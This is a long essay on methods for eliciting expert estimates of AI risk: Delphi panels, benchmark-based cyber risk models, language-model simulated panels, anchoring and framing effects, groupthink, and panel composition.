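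Under the strict 60% rule, experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most at the extremes. Part of this pattern comes from arithmetic. The scale ends at 5, so a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, and only a few more need to choose it to reach 60%. A median of 3 can occur when fewer than a third chose 3.

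Each expert gave a whole distribution for severity, so the researchers did not apply a consensus rule to those estimates. The catastrophe figures that attracted most attention therefore summarize the views of a divided panel. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of the answers. Random choices would have put each risk in 12.5% of them.

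It is also unclear how much the three rounds changed participants' answers, because the paper's main results are from the end of the process and aren't compared with the first round. Participants saw histograms and other people's reasons, but the survey filled in their previous answers. This saved time on a very long questionnaire but made it easiest to leave answers unchanged.

In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the paper's authors, says that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. The paper makes a similar argument, but it also says that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Engineers can check much of a nuclear or aviation risk estimate against records of failed pumps and engines. An average of beliefs about AI is good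 evidence that many specialists are worried, and a reason to look harder at the risks. But comparing that average with a limit designed for engineering estimates requires more confidence in the numbers than the authors express.

### From benchmark scores to cyber harm

A safety measure usually changes one step on the way to harm, so an estimate for that step is more useful than a general rating of alarm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to produce such an estimate for malware in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They used Cybench, a benchmark that tests AI models on 40 professional-level hacking exercises.

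A benchmark score does not directly measure crime, so the researchers asked experts to estimate how the two are related. According to Lorenz and Fritz, who later repeated the study with language models, cybersecurity experts read the description of an exercise and assumed that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve. They then estimated the chance that an attacker with access to this model would succeed in developing malware, compared with a baseline of 25% without AI. They did this for five exercises, ordered by how long people had taken to first solve them. Someone can later test a new model, find the hardest exercise it solves, and look up the corresponding probability.

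*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach. One scenario involved ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Experts estimated how AI would change ten quantities in this scenario, including the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the size of the ransom.

A simplified example shows what happens to an estimate once it enters such a model. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and that one in ten attempts with working malware succeeds (both figures are invented). Among the baseline figures in Barrett and colleagues' scenario, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. With the 25% chance of developing malware from the earlier study, the expected annual loss from ransoms is

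1,000 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.3 × $550,000 ≈ $4.1 million

If experts judge that a new model raises the chance of developing malware to 40%, the loss rises to $6.6 million. A safeguard that completely removed the model's help would be worth up to about $2.5 million a year in avoided ransoms. An official could compare that figure with the cost of a filter, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which assumption to dispute.

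The weakness of this method is that the result can depend on which experts are asked. Murray and colleagues had two panels of experts, whose estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. If one panel said 30% and the other 46.6%, the filter would be worth about $0.8 million on the first estimate and $3.6 million on the second. At a price of $2 million, it would be worth buying only on the second estimate, even though the panels agreed on every other number.

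Errors can also build up as the model multiplies more estimates. If experts set each of ten factors 20% too high, the result will be about six times the true value. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, which is a good reason to split a hard question into easier ones. But experts who overrate AI on one step may well overrate it on the others.

Experts also have to judge how the benchmark relates to the crime. A hacking exercise has a known solution and a clear end, whereas an attacker has to find a target, avoid detection and get paid. Some experts in the Murray study thought one exercise had taken people a long time for reasons unrelated to its technical difficulty, so even the five exercises' order of difficulty was open to dispute. Murray and colleagues call their work a preliminary demonstration and suggest using the results to make "indicative" estimates for future models. They propose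 larger panels, more discussion and more rounds.

Eliciting a risk model takes a great deal of expert time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general procedure based on the IDEA protocol. Its risk models often have tens of quantities, each needing an estimate for five levels of AI capability. With 20 quantities, each expert makes 100 estimates, and answering IDEA's four questions for each estimate in two rounds takes 800 answers. The procedure therefore spreads the rounds over a longer period, during which a new AI model may come out.

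### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* tries to remove this burden by replacing the human experts with language models. The organisers write down the question and the evidence. One model then plays five panel members, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a security compliance officer, who each give an estimate, a range and reasons. The rounds follow the usual Delphi steps, with a model acting as mediator and summarising the answers.

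In the tests on AI agents' success rates described earlier, panels built on two leading models were typically off by about five percentage points, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Panels built on two of the three freely downloadable models tested did about as well as those built on the leading ones. This would matter to a regulator that did not want to use a company's own model to judge how dangerous the company's products are.

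Most of the panels' accuracy came from knowing which agent was which. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and results was below zero on two of the three benchmarks. Describing the benchmark barely helped, but naming the agents raised the correlation sharply. With both, it reached 0.97 and 0.92. The panels were therefore good at using what they knew about existing models, but judging how a criminal would use a new model takes a somewhat different skill.

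The accuracy test also used only one round, in which five simulated experts answered and the researchers averaged their answers. The test therefore supports asking language models for estimates, but it doesn't show whether exchanging reasons in later rounds makes those estimates more accurate. The simulated experts' ranges were also poor, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

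Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones on quantities that nobody can observe. On the malware question, a panel using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from one of Murray's panels by five points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. A panel using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, differing by 12.8 points on average. On the ransomware scenario, the models' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but less close for counts, such as the number of attackers.

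The simulated panels matched human experts less closely on longer forecasts in a different field. In a 2019 study, climate scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level. Their median for 2050 under high warming was 120 millimetres, while both simulated panels gave about 65. Agreement with people is weak evidence of accuracy, since the people may be wrong, but a gap this large would at least give an organiser reason to investigate.

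### Whether simulated experts make independent errors

Averaging estimates improves accuracy only if the errors are at least partly independent. If n panel members have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. Five members with uncorrelated errors count as five. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 1.2, and a hundred members would still count as only 1.25. Adding simulated experts costs almost nothing, but it would also achieve almost nothing if they all made the same mistakes.

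Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that giving one model five job descriptions does little to make its estimates independent. In the first round of the ransomware questions, different characters on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same character on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. In another test, on the malware questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters (forecasters with an excellent record) changed the panels' estimates by only two or three points.

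These figures measure how far the estimates differ, which is only indirect evidence of correlated errors, since five simulated experts could agree closely because they are all right. The ransom question gives a clearer case of a shared mistake. The briefing listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount paid by those who do ($550,000), and the panel was supposed to estimate how AI would change the second figure. But four of the five members started from the product of the two, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. The same mistake occurred in the panel built on the other company's model, so using two models would not have removed it.

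Such a mistake can seriously distort a risk model. If an analyst multiplied the $165,000 by the payment rate again, the estimated loss would be 70% too low, and five nearly identical answers would make it look reliable. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between different models, because the mediator's summary makes a panel look more certain than it should. Human experts also move towards the group's average, but they at least start with different training and experience.

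Lorenz and Fritz found the ransom mistake by reading the simulated experts' reasons. They reworded the question and ran the panel again, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. They also added newer observations to the sea-level briefing and got revised estimates, 11% to 28% lower for GPT-5.1, without anchoring on the previous answers. Correcting an ambiguous question after a human study means persuading busy people to come back, so an organiser could sensibly test the questionnaire on a few different language models first, fix whatever they misinterpret, and then give it to the human experts.

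## Experiments on anchoring, question wording and group pressure

An organiser can find and fix an ambiguous question, such as the one about ransoms that misled the simulated experts. Other influences on an estimate are harder to detect because the person making it does not notice them. Psychologists study these influences by changing one thing at a time, such as a number in the question or how much participants know about each other's answers.

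### Anchoring in laypeople and professionals

In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. Each participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

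The anchoring index, a common measure of anchoring, divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors. Here it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 36%. An index of 0% would mean that the wheel had no influence, and 100% would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

Most people know little about the membership of the United Nations, so they might rely on any number they are given. But anchors also influence professionals in their own field. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents to tour and value a house, and gave them different listing prices. According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754, which gives an anchoring index of 48.5%. A later field experiment,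 in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, produced an index of 67% for estate agents.

However, a listing price can reflect something the seller knows about the house, such as a leaking roof, so an agent who gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Experiments on judges used numbers the judges should have ignored. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes one in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months. The difference in sentences was about 36% of the difference in demands, the same anchoring index as for the wheel.

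Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reviews two experiments on sentencing. In the first, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation, which they were told was randomly generated. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences. In the second, which *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) also reports, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice that the researchers had secretly loaded. Although 79% called the number irrelevant to their decision, it influenced their sentences. Across this group's studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their judgements.

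Anchoring has held up well when other laboratories repeated the experiments, unlike several other well-known psychological effects. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* tested 13 effects on 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Ten replicated consistently, including anchoring, which appeared on all four questions that tested it and was larger than in the original study. The anchors were true statements, though. For example, participants read that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, or less than 6,000, and then estimated the distance. The project is therefore better evidence about the influence of figures in a briefing than about the influence of random numbers, such as those from a spun wheel.

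The exact setting also seems to matter little for most effects of this kind. *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 sets of results from 13 such projects, some of them on anchoring, and found no significant variation between laboratories in 48 of the 68.

### Two explanations and the remedies they suggest

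Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. In one of their demonstrations, students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. The median answer was 2,250, but only 512 when the same numbers were in ascending order, presumably because the first few steps gave a smaller result to start from.

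If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, more effort should reduce it. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found in 2005 that payments and warnings did reduce anchoring on starting points people had come up with themselves. But payments did not reduce anchoring on the number from the wheel, and Englich cites an experiment in which warning people about anchoring did not help either. She also points out that insufficient adjustment cannot easily explain why a plausible anchor influences people, because someone who finds a number acceptable has no reason to move away from it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor.

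The main alternative explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To decide whether 65% is too high, people look for facts that would make 65% plausible, and those facts are still fresh in their minds when they give their own estimate. On this account, an anchor should have less influence if the comparison and the estimate concern different things, such as a building's height and then its width. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler found this in 1997, and it is hard to explain by the number alone.

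If anchoring works through selective recall, recalling facts that contradict the anchor should weaken its effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this in 2000 by asking car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. The price influenced the experts' valuations much less when they first had to say what might be wrong with it. If a developer claims that its filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, an organiser could ask each expert how the true figure could be far lower before asking for an estimate.

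An anchor can also work as a hint. If a questionnaire asks whether a risk is above or below 10%, a sensible expert may assume the organiser has some reason to think it is near 10%. The loaded dice experiment shows that anchoring does not depend on such hints, but in a real survey the hints probably add to the effect.

The IDEA protocol's practice of withholding background figures makes sense under any of these explanations, but experts sometimes need such figures. In the malware study by Murray and colleagues, the experts had to know the 25% baseline to estimate how much AI would add to it, although the baseline may also have kept their answers close to 25%.

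### Wording and forecasts about AI

The format in which people are asked to answer a question can change their answers a great deal, even when the question includes no background figures. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the probability that this would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

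The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 34 years with fixed periods but after 17 years with fixed probabilities, even though respondents give points on the same curve in both formats and the results should match. The format also affected the answers to every prediction question in the first survey of this series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that timelines were 57% shorter with fixed probabilities in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers.

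Nobody knows which question format is more accurate for AI, so Grace and colleagues weight both equally. This is a reasonable compromise, but a reader who sees only the combined date of 2047 cannot tell how much it depends on that weighting.

Tversky and Kahneman had compared similar formats on 24 quantities with known values, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high, or a 10% chance of being too low. A second group gave the odds on those same values. To match the first group, their answers should have been around 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. The groups erred in opposite directions. Events the first group considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time, while events the second group considered 34% likely on average happened 26% of the time.

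Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the second group may have started from even odds. This alone cannot explain the AI result, because pulling every probability towards 50% flattens a respondent's curve but doesn't change the year in which it crosses 50%. Perhaps the periods in the question are anchors too, and mentioning 50 years makes a distant date seem natural. A survey could test this by replacing 50 years with 30 for a random half of the respondents.

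Answers given as years have no upper limit, so extreme ones can distort the mean, as they did with the starfish. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), one set of 377 answers from the public had a median of 2050 but a mean of 2118.

Grace and colleagues found an even larger gap when they asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. The forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would remain. But the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would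 be among the last to be automated. If selective recall affected their forecasts, people who had just thought of a job that is hard to automate would give later dates, but the survey could not separate this effect from those of the other differences.

The most extreme effect of question format appeared in estimates of the risk of human extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks held by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. A follow-up survey of the same sample asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and gave ten examples, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for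 extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. A government willing to accept a one-in-a-million risk would respond to one set of answers as an emergency and have no concern about the other.

The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. People who think extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% because it feels like the smallest normal percentage. Several of the examples were tiny probabilities, which could have anchored people towards lower answers. The public may also have no stable estimate. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two online samples of over 200 people who answered an identically worded question about extinction. Their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, which differ by a factor of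 100,000.

It is unclear how far this applies to experts, whose median for extinction caused by AI was 3% in the tournament. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts because most already had views on the subject. That is plausible, but even a reduction by a factor of 1,000 would lower the experts' median from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

Limiting people to a few broad categories is a poor way around the problem. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which publishes forecasts of mass killing, quotes the psychologist Barbara Mellers on geopolitical forecasting research. She and her colleagues found that verbal phrases and scales with too few categories made forecasts less accurate and lost information from the best forecasters.

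A question can also measure something other than what its organisers report. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. It first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. But an expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose a description will answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that figure. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out. The critics also complained that even the "slow" description had AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Experts had no less ambitious description to choose, although a co-author replied that the words "best matching" allowed them to choose "slow" for anything slower.

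Finally, people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on a 50% chance, although the chance of seven in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%. They seem to start from the 90% and adjust too little. An expert who estimates the chance of a biological attack without breaking it into steps could make the same mistake, because the attacker has to succeed at every step. People make the opposite mistake with a system that fails if any one of its many parts fails, such as a nuclear reactor. They start from the small chance that one part will fail, and underestimate the chance that the system will.

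### Conformity and groupthink

Other people's answers can influence an estimate just as a number in the question can, and having to disagree with them in person adds pressure. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. Participants conformed much less if even one actor gave the right answer.

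Irving Janis applied the idea of conformity to government in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He studied American foreign policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He argued that close-knit groups of advisers had cared more about staying united than about examining alternatives. In his theory, groupthink is most likely when a cohesive group has little contact with outsiders, no methodical way to compare options, a leader who promotes a preferred option and a stressful decision to make. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects.

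Janis compared these failures with successes such as the Marshall Plan, but he already knew how each decision had turned out, which makes it easy to find signs of bad thinking in the failures. Laboratory tests avoid this problem and have given mixed results. Matie Flowers (1977) trained some group leaders to state their own preference early and others to encourage discussion. Groups whose leaders stated a preference early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, as Janis predicted. Cohesion, which is central to his theory, made no significant difference.

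In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined the results of several experiments and found that cohesion tended to harm decisions if it came from members liking each other, but to improve them if it came from commitment to the task. On this evidence, a company has more reason to keep its chief executive from speaking first than to break up an experienced safety team. Few experiments have tested the whole theory at once, and students in a laboratory are under much less pressure than a president's advisers.

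### Facts that only one member knows

A group can make a poor decision even if nobody feels any pressure to agree. Suppose three officials are choosing between filters and an audit. All three know the same two advantages of filters, and each also knows a different advantage of the audit. Each official arrives preferring filters, having seen two advantages for filters and only one for the audit. Together, however, they know three advantages of the audit. If every advantage matters equally, the audit is the better choice, but they will find this out only if each official mentions the advantage that the others don't know.

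Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in a 1985 experiment in which groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the researchers divided his advantages among the members.

Groups are more likely to discuss shared facts partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all know has a 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact only one of them knows. People also tend to defend the option they preferred at the start, and to trust facts more when someone else can confirm them.

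The effect has been consistent. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts. The experimenters decided in advance which facts existed and which option was best, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real panels, which can look things up or meet again. But members of a panel on AI risk may well each know things the others don't. For example, a biologist may know why a laboratory step usually fails, while a security specialist knows how people get around a filter.

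### Seeing other people's estimates

Most elicitation procedures show panel members the group's estimates and let them revise their own. Jan Lorenz and three colleagues tested the effect of this in 2011 with 144 students in Zurich. The students answered factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, five times each and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw no other answers, some saw their group's average and some saw every answer in their group. Among students who saw other people's answers, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the groups' collective estimates did not become significantly more accurate.

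Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more encouraging result in 2017. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and had them estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of calories in a meal. In decentralized networks, every participant saw the average answer of the same number of neighbours and could revise their own answer twice, and the groups' average estimates became more accurate. In centralized networks, where everyone saw the answer of one central person, the average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not this made it more accurate.

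A simple model can reconcile the two studies. Suppose each person moves part of the way towards the group's average, x̄. If person i starts with the estimate xᵢ and gives it the weight aᵢ, the new estimate is

aᵢxᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)x̄

If experts revise their estimates towards the group average, and all give their own estimate the same weight, the range shrinks but the average stays the same. Suppose four experts expect 2, 4, 6 and 20 incidents, which average 8. If they all move halfway towards 8, their estimates become 5, 6, 7 and 14, which still average 8. The experts are much closer to agreement, but their average is no more accurate than before.

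The average changes only if some people are more stubborn than others. Suppose the true number is 4. If the first three experts move only a tenth of the way and the fourth moves halfway, the average falls to 6.8. If the first three move halfway and the fourth only a tenth, it rises to 9.2. Becker and colleagues found that their more accurate participants tended to revise less, which improved the average. On a panel, the most stubborn member may instead be the most senior. Accurate experts may also have no way of knowing that they are accurate when a risk is unprecedented.

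Group members can also influence each other too little. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed most about AI. One participant recalled that replies to written comments often took more than a week, and by then people had forgotten the details of the original forecast.

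### Which remedies have experimental support

There is good evidence that making private estimates first protects against conformity. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with variations, and found that participants conformed much less if they had written down their own answer before hearing the others. But people become attached to their first answer. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that people who had formed a preference from incomplete facts often kept it after they saw all the facts, even without a group to influence them. A panel should therefore exchange evidence before anyone makes an estimate, even a private one, or at least treat the first round as a draft.

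Deutsch and Gerard also found that participants conformed less when they answered anonymously than face to face. They still conformed somewhat, probably because they took other people's answers as evidence. Anonymity can hide useful information, such as which panel member has worked in a virus laboratory.

Groups decide better with assigned critics than with none, and sincere critics seem to help even more. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that had to argue against a proposal produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although members of the consensus groups were happier with the process. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought of more original ideas after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone who had been told to disagree. In hidden-profile experiments that Schulz-Hardt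 and colleagues published in 2006, groups whose members started with different preferences found the best option more often, even when none of them had preferred it at first. Organisers can get sincere disagreement only by choosing panel members who don't already agree.

Experiments partly support asking people for reasons before numbers, but the benefit depends on which reasons they give. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after they listed reasons why their answer might be wrong. Listing reasons why it might be right did not help. Groups may also benefit from sharing reasons before anyone announces a preference. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who first learned the other members' preferences paid less attention to the facts and made worse decisions. None of these experiments involved AI risk, and they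 support the individual steps of the procedure better than any particular order.

The case for neutral answer ranges rests mostly on custom, because it is doubtful that any range is neutral. In a German study from 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching for more than two and a half hours. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% did. People apparently took the middle of the scale to be normal. For catastrophic risk, a scale from 0% to 100% would be no more neutral than one from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100.

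Some evidence also goes against the IDEA protocol's rule of asking for the limits before the best guess. Richard Block and David Harper found in 1991 that people who wrote down a best guess first gave less overconfident ranges.

An organiser who cannot find a neutral format can measure the format's effect by randomly assigning half the panel to each of two formats and publishing both results. This worked for Grace and colleagues because they had thousands of respondents. With a panel of 20 experts, the two halves' average answers would have to differ by well over one standard deviation for the organiser to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

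## How the choice of panel members changes the answer

An organiser can randomise the format of a question within a panel, but most studies have only one panel, so nobody learns what a different group would have answered. Medicine is a partial exception, because researchers have given separate panels the same evidence and the same list of patients, then compared their ratings.

### Medical panels that rated the same treatments

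Most of these comparisons use the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, developed in the 1980s to measure how often doctors overused or underused a procedure. *Management of Infants with Brief Resolved Unexplained Events (BRUE)*, which applies the method to paediatrics, explains that a treatment is "appropriate" if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

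A core team reviews the research and draws up patient scenarios. In *ESSKA consensus initiative*, which describes how knee surgeons use the method, the scenarios form a grid that combines features such as symptoms, medical history and test results. Each panel member reads the review and privately rates the treatment in every scenario from 1 (the harms far outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits far outweigh the harms). The panel then meets to discuss the ratings, and everyone rates again. A median of 7 to 9 makes the treatment appropriate, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. The treatment is uncertain if the median falls in between, or if the members are sharply divided, whatever the median.

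A standard panel has nine members. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, five are academics and four are practising clinicians, and the organisers choose them so that no specialty dominates.

In 1995, Ian Coulter, Alan Adams and Paul Shekelle studied the effect of one profession dominating a panel by comparing two panels that had rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. One consisted entirely of chiropractors, who perform manipulation for a living, and the other mixed chiropractors with physicians from several specialties. The all-chiropractor panel considered manipulation appropriate for more kinds of patient.

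Self-interest is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but experience and prior belief could also explain it. Chiropractors see patients improve after treatment, including some who would have improved anyway, and people who doubt that manipulation works seldom become chiropractors. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. It also can't show which panel was right, since the chiropractors may have known things about manipulation that the physicians did not.

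Doctors show the same pattern as chiropractors. James Kahan and colleagues found in 1996 that doctors who performed a procedure rated it most favourably, followed by doctors in related specialties and then by primary care doctors. Andrew Hutchings and Rosalind Raine also found, in their 2006 review of formal consensus methods in health care, that clinicians tended to favour treatments they provided. Nationality matters too, as in the 1980s, when a British panel judged fewer uses of heart procedures appropriate than an American panel that had the same review of the research.

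Panels chosen the same way can also differ by chance. Shekelle and colleagues measured this in 1998 by setting up three panels for each of two procedures, coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart) and hysterectomy. Each panel had nine members from several specialties, chosen at random from experts nominated by specialty societies. Pairs of heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios, while pairs of hysterectomy panels agreed in 70% to 88%.

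The figures for the heart panels look better than they are, because panels that call very few scenarios inappropriate will agree on most of them by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two panels each call 5% of scenarios inappropriate. If they chose those scenarios at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of all scenarios (0.95² + 0.05²). Agreement of 95% then gives a kappa of only about 0.47. Shekelle and colleagues reported kappas of 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels on this question, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa was higher, at 0.83, when the heart panels judged which patients needed the procedure. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the ratings could help compare groups of patients but should not, on their own, determine one patient's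 care.

Two AI safety panels chosen in the same way may disagree by chance, as the two malware panels in the study by Murray and colleagues may have done. A panel of developers may also disagree systematically with a panel of outsiders. It would be easy to copy Coulter's design by having nine people who build AI models and nine people from a mixture of fields rate the same audits and filters using the same briefing.

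### Why adding similar experts helps little

A larger panel makes the answer depend less on chance, but does little to reduce errors that the members share. The formula used earlier for simulated experts applies to people too. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n estimates has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, the same as for n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With r = 0.5, 16 experts are equivalent to 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. A thousand would still be equivalent to slightly less than two, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r.

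It helps much more to recruit from another group whose members make different mistakes. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each of two groups but only 0.1 between them:

| Panel | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|
| 16 from one group | 1.9 |
| 1 from each group | 1.8 |
| 2 from each group | 2.4 |
| 8 from each group | 3.0 |

A panel of four people from two groups is therefore more useful than a panel of any size from one group. A government that can afford only a small panel should focus on finding a second kind of expert.

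The case for adding outsiders to a panel assumes that they are about as accurate as the insiders. If an outsider's typical error is twice as large as an insider's and unrelated to it, the average of their two estimates has a variance of (1 + 4)/4, or 1.25 times that of the insider alone. The organiser would then do better to ask only the insider. A panel on biological weapons, for example, should not include people who know little about the subject just for variety.

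Shared errors also make a panel look more certain than it should. If an analyst calculates the margin of error from the spread of the members' answers, the result leaves out any mistake they all share. For 16 experts whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the true standard error is about four times the one the analyst would report.

Nobody knows the value of r for AI risk, because measuring errors requires knowing the true answers. An organiser could estimate r from test questions like those in Cooke's classical model, but the estimate might not apply to questions about catastrophes.

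### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best-known comparison of experts' forecasts of such risks with those of superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute on the tournament's biological questions.

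The experts gave much higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters did. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For extinction caused by any pathogen, natural or engineered, the biological risk specialists' median was 1.01%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%.

A panel that combined the groups could report either group's median, depending on its mix of members. Suppose nine people answer the AI question, and each gives their own group's median. If five are experts and four are superforecasters, the panel's median is 3%. Replacing one expert with a superforecaster lowers it to 0.38%.

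The label "expert" covers a mixed group. Of the 14 specialists in biological risk who started, eight were graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey, which produced the 1.01% figure. Some came through a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extinction risks unusually seriously. The organisers also approached groups that work on such risks. When a commenter asked whether this had attracted people who worried more than most of their colleagues, Williams and the institute agreed that it probably had, and said they expected these experts to be more concerned than, for example, people at a global health security conference.

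The superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title mostly by forecasting near-term events, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to forecasts about the year 2100. They may have learned from short-term questions that dramatic changes rarely happen, and that rule would mislead them if one were coming.

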